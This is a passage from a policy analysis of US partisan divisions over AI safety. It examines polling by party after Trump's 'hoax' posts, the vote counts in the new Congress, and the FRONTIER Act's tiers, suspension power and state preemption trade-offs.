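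OpenAI's reputation shows the growing partisan gap most clearly. In 2024 its score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 it was 12 points higher. Nvidia, Meta and X also became relatively more popular with Republicans. Axios Harris also found that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI in the past year. The Washington Times links the shift to Trump's support for the industry and OpenAI's move toward profit.

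Worry about AI may be diverging by party too. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried, up seven points from two years earlier. Worry rose ten points among Democrats and 13 among liberals, and Fox did not list Republicans among the groups with large increases. Only some views of AI, then, are sorting by party. All of this evidence predates Trump's "hoax" posts.

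### Republicans before and after the "hoax" posts

The third test is whether voters change their views when their leaders speak. Besides his posts of September 14, 2026, Trump told the All-In Summit by phone that month that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. No pollster appears to have published Republicans' answers to the same question from both before and after September 14.

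The closest pair of results seems to fit Zaller's theory of party cues. In the YouGov poll that ended on June 1, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll that started ten days after the posts, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said so. The gap between the parties would have grown from five points to 22 in four months, mostly because fewer Republicans held this view.

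The drop among Republicans is probably too big to be chance, but it doesn't prove that Trump's posts caused it. YouGov and AP-NORC recruit their respondents differently and did not word the question identically. Their results also differ on the least controversial answer, for reasons unrelated to Trump. Only 1% told YouGov that AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8% in the AP-NORC poll. Some of the 12-point drop may therefore come from differences between the polls.

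Other events between June and late September included the Hugging Face breach, Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown and the Sanders–Casar bill. Republicans could have been reacting against Sanders or Amodei without knowing about Trump's posts, much as Merkley and Stecula think Republicans reacted against Democrats on climate change.

Changes in who identifies as Republican could also produce a drop. Suppose 66 of 100 Republicans say that AI is moving too fast, and ten of those 66 start calling themselves independents because the president's posts annoy them. The share of Republicans who say AI is moving too fast falls to 56 of 90, or 62%, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. Trump's claim was also about AI taking over the world, whereas both polls were about how fast AI is moving. A person could think takeover is a fantasy and still want AI to develop more slowly because of jobs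 or children.

The Politico poll did ask about the danger, but its interviews ran from September 13 to 15. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) was online by about 5:20 p.m. Washington time on September 14, so some respondents answered before they could have heard of the posts and others afterward. Comparing answers by day would give a rough indication of the posts' effect, although people who answer an online survey immediately may differ from those who take two days.

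Polling on Republican views of data centers is also inconclusive. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) responded to Trump's claim that the backlash was a Democratic hoax by citing polling that put Republican opposition at 47% in the week of the posts. That is lower than the 54% Annenberg found in the summer, but the figures come from different surveys.

The best available test would be for Annenberg to interview its panel a third time. It interviewed 1,241 people in both the winter and the summer of 2026, well before the posts, so a third round would show which of them changed their answers and whether any had left their party. Annenberg would have to rely on its regulation question, because neither survey included a question on catastrophic risk.

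Anthropic's case suggests that a president's voters don't always share his hostility toward a company. In the Axios Harris results published in May, less than three months after Trump and Pete Hegseth denounced Anthropic, Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of its reputation differed by only one point, and it ranked 15th among the 100 most visible brands. It had not been in the survey before, so there is no earlier score for comparison, and Republicans might have rated it higher without the attack. Many people who rated it may also have known it mainly as the maker of a chatbot.

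### Dissent inside each party

The fourth test is whether there is little dissent within each party, and Republicans and Democrats look quite different on it. Republicans have no common position. They split almost evenly on a pause. On regulation, 58% told Annenberg that the government had done too little, 31% about the right amount, and 9% too much, so Republicans who want more regulation of AI are a majority of their party rather than a dissenting wing.

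Democrats are closer to agreement. Only 12% thought the government had regulated AI about the right amount, and 8% thought it had regulated AI too much. They agree on regulating AI about as much as strong Democrats agreed on abortion in 2012, even though Annenberg's figures include people who only lean toward the party. Democratic politicians who call for strict rules face little opposition from their own voters, while Republican politicians who oppose such rules disagree with most of theirs.

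Voters do not clearly favor either party on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Another 56% had no preference, including 39% who said neither party could do a good job and nearly two in ten who trusted both equally. Even among people who identified with a party, only about half thought their own was better on AI, and roughly three in ten said neither was. The two-point difference between the parties does not support the Democratic strategist Rob Flaherty's belief that his party has taken the lead on AI.

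In March, The Washington Times (2026) reported similar results from an NBC News poll, in which 57% of registered voters thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. According to NBC's story, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), 20% said Republicans handled AI better and 19% said Democrats did. A third said neither party was good at it, and 24% said they were about the same. If either party had claimed the issue, many more of its members would trust it on AI.

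Trump's rating on AI is poor. The AP-NORC poll found that 31% approved of how he was dealing with it and 67% disapproved, compared with an overall approval of 38% in the CNN exit poll. IBTimes UK cites a University of Massachusetts poll in which 23% said he had handled AI well and 57% said poorly. The polls used different questions, but the results suggest that some of his supporters do not approve of his handling of AI.

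In the exit poll, according to CBS News, most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Voters who opposed a data center tended to believe that AI does more harm than good, a view most voters held. On average, a Republican candidate could therefore disagree with most of the party's voters about data centers and still win, though party loyalty would not help much in a close race like the one Darline Graham lost in South Carolina.

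No one has run the fifth test, whether people judge others by their position on AI. Low trust in both parties on the issue suggests that few people currently do. If a third or more of voters think neither party is good on AI, few of them can be using a neighbor's opinion about AI to guess how that neighbor votes. Data centers may be an exception after hundreds of Democratic campaign ads mentioned them.

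### Wording, attention and how firm the views are

Support for slowing AI depends heavily on the alternative pollsters offer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. Eleven months later, after the Hugging Face breach had given people more reason to worry, Politico found 48% in favor of a pause. The Institute's question gave the pause a sensible end, while Politico also let people choose to continue development, and 22% of its respondents said they didn't know.

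Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI that managed risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. Few people will say they oppose being careful, and the question didn't suggest that being careful might mean falling behind. Goddard reported that the public split when Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind. The Fox result alone would lead a senator to conclude that voters don't mind about China, while the Politico result would suggest the opposite.

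Some questions are also ambiguous. Annenberg asked what type of impact AI would have on "U.S. competition with China". Only 5% of respondents and 4% of Republicans expected a positive one, and three in ten respondents weren't sure. A negative impact could mean that the United States would lose ground or that the rivalry would get worse, so the question can't show whether Republicans expect AI to help America win.

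Most people also don't vote on AI. In the CNN exit poll, 39% of voters named the economy as their top concern, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). Those shares add up to 100%, so CNN evidently did not offer AI as an answer. In the CBS poll, data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, which is compatible with the CNN result because a voter can name many major factors but only one top concern. No exit poll seems to have included a question about catastrophic risk.

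People also hold some views on AI more firmly than others. Annenberg compared each person's answers in the winter and the summer. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answer didn't help predict the second. The correlation was 0.55 for views on data centers, so the winter answers account for only about 30% of the variation in the summer ones. Some of the remaining variation reflects real changes of mind, given how far opinion moved. The correlation was 0.64 for whether AI will be good or bad for the country, nearly as high as the 0.66 for how often people said they used AI. By that comparison, people's general attitude to AI is fairly settled, but their view of a particular project can change within months.

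People with unsettled views are the easiest to influence, whether by party leaders, events or local campaigns. In Annenberg's summer survey, 36% of Republicans and 48% of Democrats had heard a lot or a great deal about AI, slightly lower shares than in the winter. Both shares have presumably grown since the hacking reports of August and the arguments of September. No pollster appears to have published Republican answers on AI risk broken down by attention to politics, so an early shift among the most attentive Republicans could go unnoticed if the party's average stayed stable.

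## What a partisan split would cost

Voters have sorted by party on AI much less than members of Congress have. From January 2027 neither party will be able to pass a law alone, so a split among officials could stop federal AI legislation even if most voters in both parties want it.

### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats have won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, their largest House majority since 1990 (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). They could win up to three more House seats, because three races were still open on December 2 (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). In Minnesota, a Democrat led the Republican incumbent by 324 votes going into a recount, and two Louisiana districts will hold runoffs on December 12.

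The table shows how many Republicans they would need at each step if every member voted.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259–262 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Approve a treaty in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259–262 | 28–31 |

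Absences change the last three rows but not the filibuster. Cloture takes 60 votes however many senators turn up, so a Republican's absence has the same effect as a vote against it. An override takes two-thirds of those who vote, so absences lower the number of votes needed. If ten Republican senators missed the vote, 60 of the other 90 would be enough, and Democrats would need only four Republicans to vote with them. Some Republicans might find it easier to be absent than to vote against the president.

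Overrides are rare, however. Congress overrode one of the ten vetoes of Trump's first term, on the annual defense bill, which both parties treat as essential. Overriding a veto on AI would require the votes of a quarter of Republican senators and about one in six House Republicans. Only about 16 Republicans in the two chambers worked on severe AI risk in 2026, too few for an override even if all of them returned and agreed on one bill.

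### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) shows what the two parties can trade. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The bill places greater duties on larger developers (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

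| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish a safety plan and follow it; hire an outside auditor every year |
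| Very large | The same, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Let a licensed outside organization assess its safety work continuously |

Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day. The licensed organizations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This standard is loose, because someone who expected a model to cure several diseases could accept a fairly large chance of disaster.

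The bill's strongest provision would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A suspension could cover training and internal use as well as release. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 does not include this power.

Suppose the FRONTIER Act were law in 2028, and Larkfield AI, the fictional company from the S. 2938 example, had grown into the top tier. Its outside assessor decides that a new model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and must tell the secretary within 72 hours. On September 10 the secretary serves Larkfield with a provisional order to stop using the model, which can last at most 45 days, until October 25. Larkfield has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary rejects Larkfield's case and issues a final order on October 22.

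A final order lasts 90 days, so this one would run out on January 20, 2029, the day the next president takes office. The outgoing secretary could renew it once more before leaving, but each renewal requires a new finding of danger. After that, a successor who might think such warnings are a hoax would decide whether to keep it. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

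### What each side would give up

In return for these duties, Section 9 of the July bill would stop states from imposing their own obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

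The three-year limit on preemption that Doug Fiefia criticized comes from a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft's auditing and transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July text sets no end date for the preemption or the duties.

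The July bill would limit state AI laws, as most Republicans say they want. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In exchange, Republicans would have to accept a new federal regulator with the power to stop a company's work. Companies would gain a single set of rules on audits and disclosure, and protection from improvised federal orders, but outside assessors could see their unredacted records at any time.

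Advocates of AI safety would gain the first federal power to halt a dangerous model but lose the states as a backup if a future administration neglected the law. Most of the public objections to the June draft were about losing that backup. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, now president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, and that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on loss of control but opposed the preemption. Unions also objected. Democrats disagreed among themselves. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

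On November 19, after the election, Trahan released an outline that replaces the ban with floor preemption, which leaves stricter state laws in place. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and she might go ahead without him.

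The rewrite would remove most of what industry stood to gain, because companies would have new federal duties and still have to follow stricter state laws. The wording could also cause disputes in court, for example over whether a state law that requires incident reports sooner than the federal law, but from fewer companies, protects people more or less. Broadband Breakfast noted that Trahan had not released the full text as of late November.

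Trahan could pass a bill in the House without Obernolte, even if 41 Democrats voted against it. But she needs Republican votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A floor might attract some populist Republicans, since Josh Hawley opposed the 2025 moratorium on state laws. But it would make Trump less likely to sign, because the White House wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of state laws.

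Whether the trade is worth it depends largely on how much protection the state laws already provide. Suppose an advocate rates the current state laws at 3 out of 10, the July bill at 5 and the rewrite at 10. The July bill would be a gain of 2 and the rewrite a gain of 7. If the July bill had a 30% chance of becoming law, the rewrite would be the better bet if its chance were above about 9%. If the advocate rated the state laws at 1 instead, the rewrite would need a chance above about 13%. With Trump in office, the rewrite's chance could well be below both thresholds.

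### Rules that change with the government

If AI safety became one party's issue, the rules would probably change whenever the White House changed hands. Executive orders are the easiest to undo, and Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office. Laws last longer, but they are vulnerable too. Democrats expanded health insurance tax credits in 2021 without any Republican votes, Republicans let the expansion expire, and Democrats now plan to vote on restoring it.

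People can cope with an insurance subsidy that comes and goes, though some lose coverage. Gaps in AI safety rules are worse, because one dangerous model released during a two-year gap could do harm that no later law could reverse. Companies would also have less reason to build expensive testing teams if they expected the rules to disappear.

The FRONTIER Act would be vulnerable even if Congress never amended or repealed it. It gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write most of the detailed regulations. If a president signed the act in mid-July 2028, the regulations would be due in January 2029, just as a new administration arrived. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a new Congress can cancel recent regulations by simple majorities, with no filibuster, if the president agrees. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar regulation unless Congress passes a new law. Congress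 had used this power only once before 2017, and then used it 16 times in Trump's first two years in office.

A hostile administration could also weaken the law by having the department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies it covers. The department would have to explain why the companies it released posed no catastrophic risk, and a court might disagree. But if the administration succeeded, a later one might need a new act of Congress to bring those companies back under the law, because the bill doesn't let the department lower the thresholds.

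### Different laws in different states

State governments have filled some of the gap left by Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won six governorships in November and will hold 30, their first majority since 2011, and they also won attorney general offices in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas. More states can now pass laws like California's without Republican help.

If states split by party over AI safety rules, the damage may be smaller than it looks. A developer sells the same frontier model everywhere, and keeping a separate safety plan for California would be expensive. If the company follows California's rules nationally, people in Texas benefit too. But this only works for companies that do business in a strict state, and officials in those states would have to do all the enforcement while the Justice Department task force created by Executive Order 14365 looked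 for laws to challenge.

Partisan pressure seems to have already stopped one Republican state, Utah, from joining them. Fiefia's transparency bill passed a state House committee unanimously. On February 12 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter doesn't prove that the White House changed any votes, though the timing suggests that it did.

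In June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to the same article. Fiefia was one of them, and he leads a task force on state AI policy with a Democrat from Vermont. If Republican legislators stopped writing such bills, Congress would lose the best evidence that stricter rules can suit a conservative state. Republicans in Washington would also have fewer colleagues at home asking them to leave state laws alone.

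### Treaties that need 67 senators

An agreement with China to slow or limit advanced AI would need the broadest support. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans if all 100 senators were present.

The first, Kyoto, began with the parties in agreement, though it is often remembered as a partisan failure. In July 1997, five months before the conference in Kyoto, the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries, including China. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. So neither party is likely to accept an AI treaty that binds the United States but not China.

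The Paris climate agreement is an example of the harm a partisan split can do. President Obama joined it in 2016 without asking the Senate, arguing that its emission targets were not legally binding. Trump took the country out in 2020, Biden brought it back in 2021, and Trump took it out again in January 2026. Governments that negotiate with the United States have to plan for a reversal every four years. This would be a more serious problem for an AI agreement than for Paris, because a country that paused its research while the other side waited for an election could lose its lead.

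Agreements with support in both parties have lasted longer. In 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals by 83–0, and the nuclear treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev, which Bernie Sanders cites as a model, by 93–5. Trump withdrew from the nuclear treaty in 2019 without a Senate vote, but the United States had stayed in it for 31 years, much longer than it stayed in the Paris Agreement.

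Senators also tend to trust a president of their own party to negotiate with a rival power, so a treaty that Trump signed with Xi Jinping would probably get 11 Republican votes more easily than the same treaty signed by a Democrat in 2029. Making a treaty a Democratic cause now could therefore waste the next two years, when a Republican president could negotiate it.

### Warnings that people ignore

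If a federal agency warned that an AI model could break into hospital computers, hospitals in every state would need to act quickly. Covid-19 shows how trust in scientists can fall when people judge official advice by party. The share of Republicans who told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in scientists to act in the public interest rose from 14% in April 2020 to 38% in late 2023.

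This kind of distrust probably led to deaths during the pandemic. *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) matched about 538,000 deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registrations. Before all adults could get a vaccine, Republican and Democratic voters had similar rates of excess death, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. Afterward, the rate was 43% higher among Republicans, with the difference concentrated in counties with low vaccination rates. The study had no data on who was vaccinated, so its evidence is strong but circumstantial.

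Vaccination was a personal choice, but AI warnings would mostly go to companies and the people who run computer systems, who may have a legal duty to respond. The government would still need the public's cooperation in some emergencies, for example if it had to shut down a popular AI service. Pew's 2025 results suggest that trust in the government's ability to regulate AI already depends partly on who is president, so Democrats could be less willing to cooperate under one administration and Republicans under the next.

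### Whether bipartisan laws pass more often and last longer

Political scientists have mostly found that support from both parties helps bills pass. In *Non-Party Government* (2019), James Curry and Frances Lee examined the votes on all laws Congress enacted from 1973 to 2016. The coalitions behind recent laws were nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s, although the parties had moved much further apart. Majority parties had become more disciplined but no better at enacting their own agendas. When they succeeded, they usually had substantial support from the minority party.

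In *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (2023), Laurel Harbridge-Yong, Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman found that legislators who drew a larger share of their cosponsors from the other party were more effective lawmakers. They measured effectiveness by how far each member's bills advanced, giving more weight to important bills. The finding held for both the majority and the minority, including through the recent decades of polarization.

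Neither result shows that adding a Republican cosponsor by itself makes a bill more likely to pass. Uncontroversial bills easily attract cosponsors and pass, and skilled legislators may be good at both recruiting cosponsors and passing bills. S. 2938 has had sponsors from both parties since Hawley introduced it, but it has never had a committee vote. The research is more useful as a warning about relying on one party, since even large, united majorities rarely pass laws without support from the other party.

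The evidence on how long laws last is more mixed. *After Enactment* (Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, 2010) followed federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that a program's chances of survival depended heavily on how the partisan makeup of Congress changed after the program was created. That supports the worry that a Democratic AI law would be at risk in a Republican Congress.

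Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) that major laws passed under divided government, when no single party controls both Congress and the White House, were more likely to be amended later. Any AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 would be passed under divided government. But an amendment isn't a repeal, and a frontier AI law would soon be out of date if Congress never amended it. Advocates should probably want a law that is hard to repeal and easy to amend, but the research on durability doesn't measure those qualities separately.

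### The case for letting one party own the issue

Congress can easily neglect an issue that neither party claims. Its leaders have limited floor time and prefer to use it on subjects that help their party. By mid-September, none of the 11 bills from Obernolte's package that cleared committee in July had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December, according to Saxena. But Republican leaders had no strong reason to make time for it, whereas Democrats who had campaigned on AI would have one.

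So far that effect is weak. The Korea Times reports that the Democrats' agenda for their first 100 days starts with Medicaid, health insurance credits and oversight of Trump. Incoming committee leaders have also lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

Large laws do pass on party lines. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 got no Republican votes on final passage. Republicans tried to repeal it in 2017, when millions of people relied on it for insurance, and the Senate rejected the last repeal bill by 51 votes to 49. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidized clean energy, passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, and Republicans ended many of its subsidies in 2025.

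Democrats couldn't use either route for AI safety in the new Congress. They had 60 senators when the health care bill first passed the Senate, and the climate law was a budget bill, which can't easily carry safety rules for AI developers. An AI law would also lack the health law's main defense, which is that voters would feel the loss of their insurance. A successful AI law would prevent a disaster, and voters wouldn't feel its loss in the same way.

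The best argument against bipartisanship is that it often produces weak laws. After a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, 15 Republican senators joined Democrats to pass the first major federal gun law in almost 30 years. It tightened background checks for buyers under 21 but did not require checks on all private sales, a measure most Americans support. On AI, the parties agree most easily about electricity costs. On November 9, 2026, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the energy costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill would do little for people worried about losing control of AI.

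Whether a weak law is better than none depends on what other rules it blocks. Gun control advocates gave up no state laws to get the 2022 act, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would make AI safety advocates give up state rules, so they have more reason to be choosy about which federal law they accept.

### What advocates could do

Advocates could try to keep both parties' support by using different messengers for each. Research on how Republicans react to Democratic messengers on climate supports this approach. Steinhauser's work with conservative parents and pastors follows it, as does the Republican arm of the Public First network. Lau and colleagues mention another possible messenger, the business leaders' group Leadership Now Project, which wants mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government power to halt dangerous models.

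A coalition built by separate messengers can split when it has to agree on a bill. People who joined because of chatbots and children may be satisfied by a law that protects minors and blocks every other state AI rule, while people who joined for a pause will regard that law as a defeat. The messengers can also undermine each other, because opponents will trace their funding to the same donors, as they did with Humans First. If groups disclosed their donors early, opponents would at least be unable to present the shared funding as a discovery.

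Narrower demands would leave less to disagree about, and incident reporting is the strongest candidate. It appears in the July bill, Trahan's rewrite, Fiefia's Utah bill and a policy framework by Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. It also produces evidence both parties can examine, which might help later. Governments had measurements of the damage when they agreed to protect the ozone layer, and a public record of incidents would be the closest equivalent for AI.

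Narrower bills are not guaranteed to succeed, however. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill was much narrower than their 2023 plan, yet it gained only one cosponsor in its first year. Narrow bills can also include broad preemption of state law, which would leave people less protected than before. An incident reporting bill that set a federal minimum and let states go further would avoid this, but industry would have little reason to support it.

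Instead of permanent preemption, Congress could offer Republicans a version of the June draft's idea, in which both the duties and the limits on states expire after a few years. Each side would then have a reason to negotiate again. Fiefia is right that a lot could go wrong in three years while states were unable to respond. A shorter period, or one that ends early if the Commerce Department misses its deadlines, would address part of his objection.

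The remaining strategy is to try to pass laws with only one party's support. This already works at the state level, as California and New York have shown. At the federal level, supporters would have to wait until at least January 2029 for a sympathetic president, and even then a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate unless Democrats abolished the filibuster. If they did, a later Republican majority could repeal the law with 51 votes.

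How harmful that wait seems depends on how soon someone expects dangerous AI, so two advocates who agree about everything else could recommend opposite strategies. An advocate who thinks the worst risks are 20 years away could reasonably wait for Democrats to build a majority and write a strong law. One who took the July breach as a sign that the risks are already here would have good reason to seek the votes of four Republican senators now, and to accept a narrower bill to get them.
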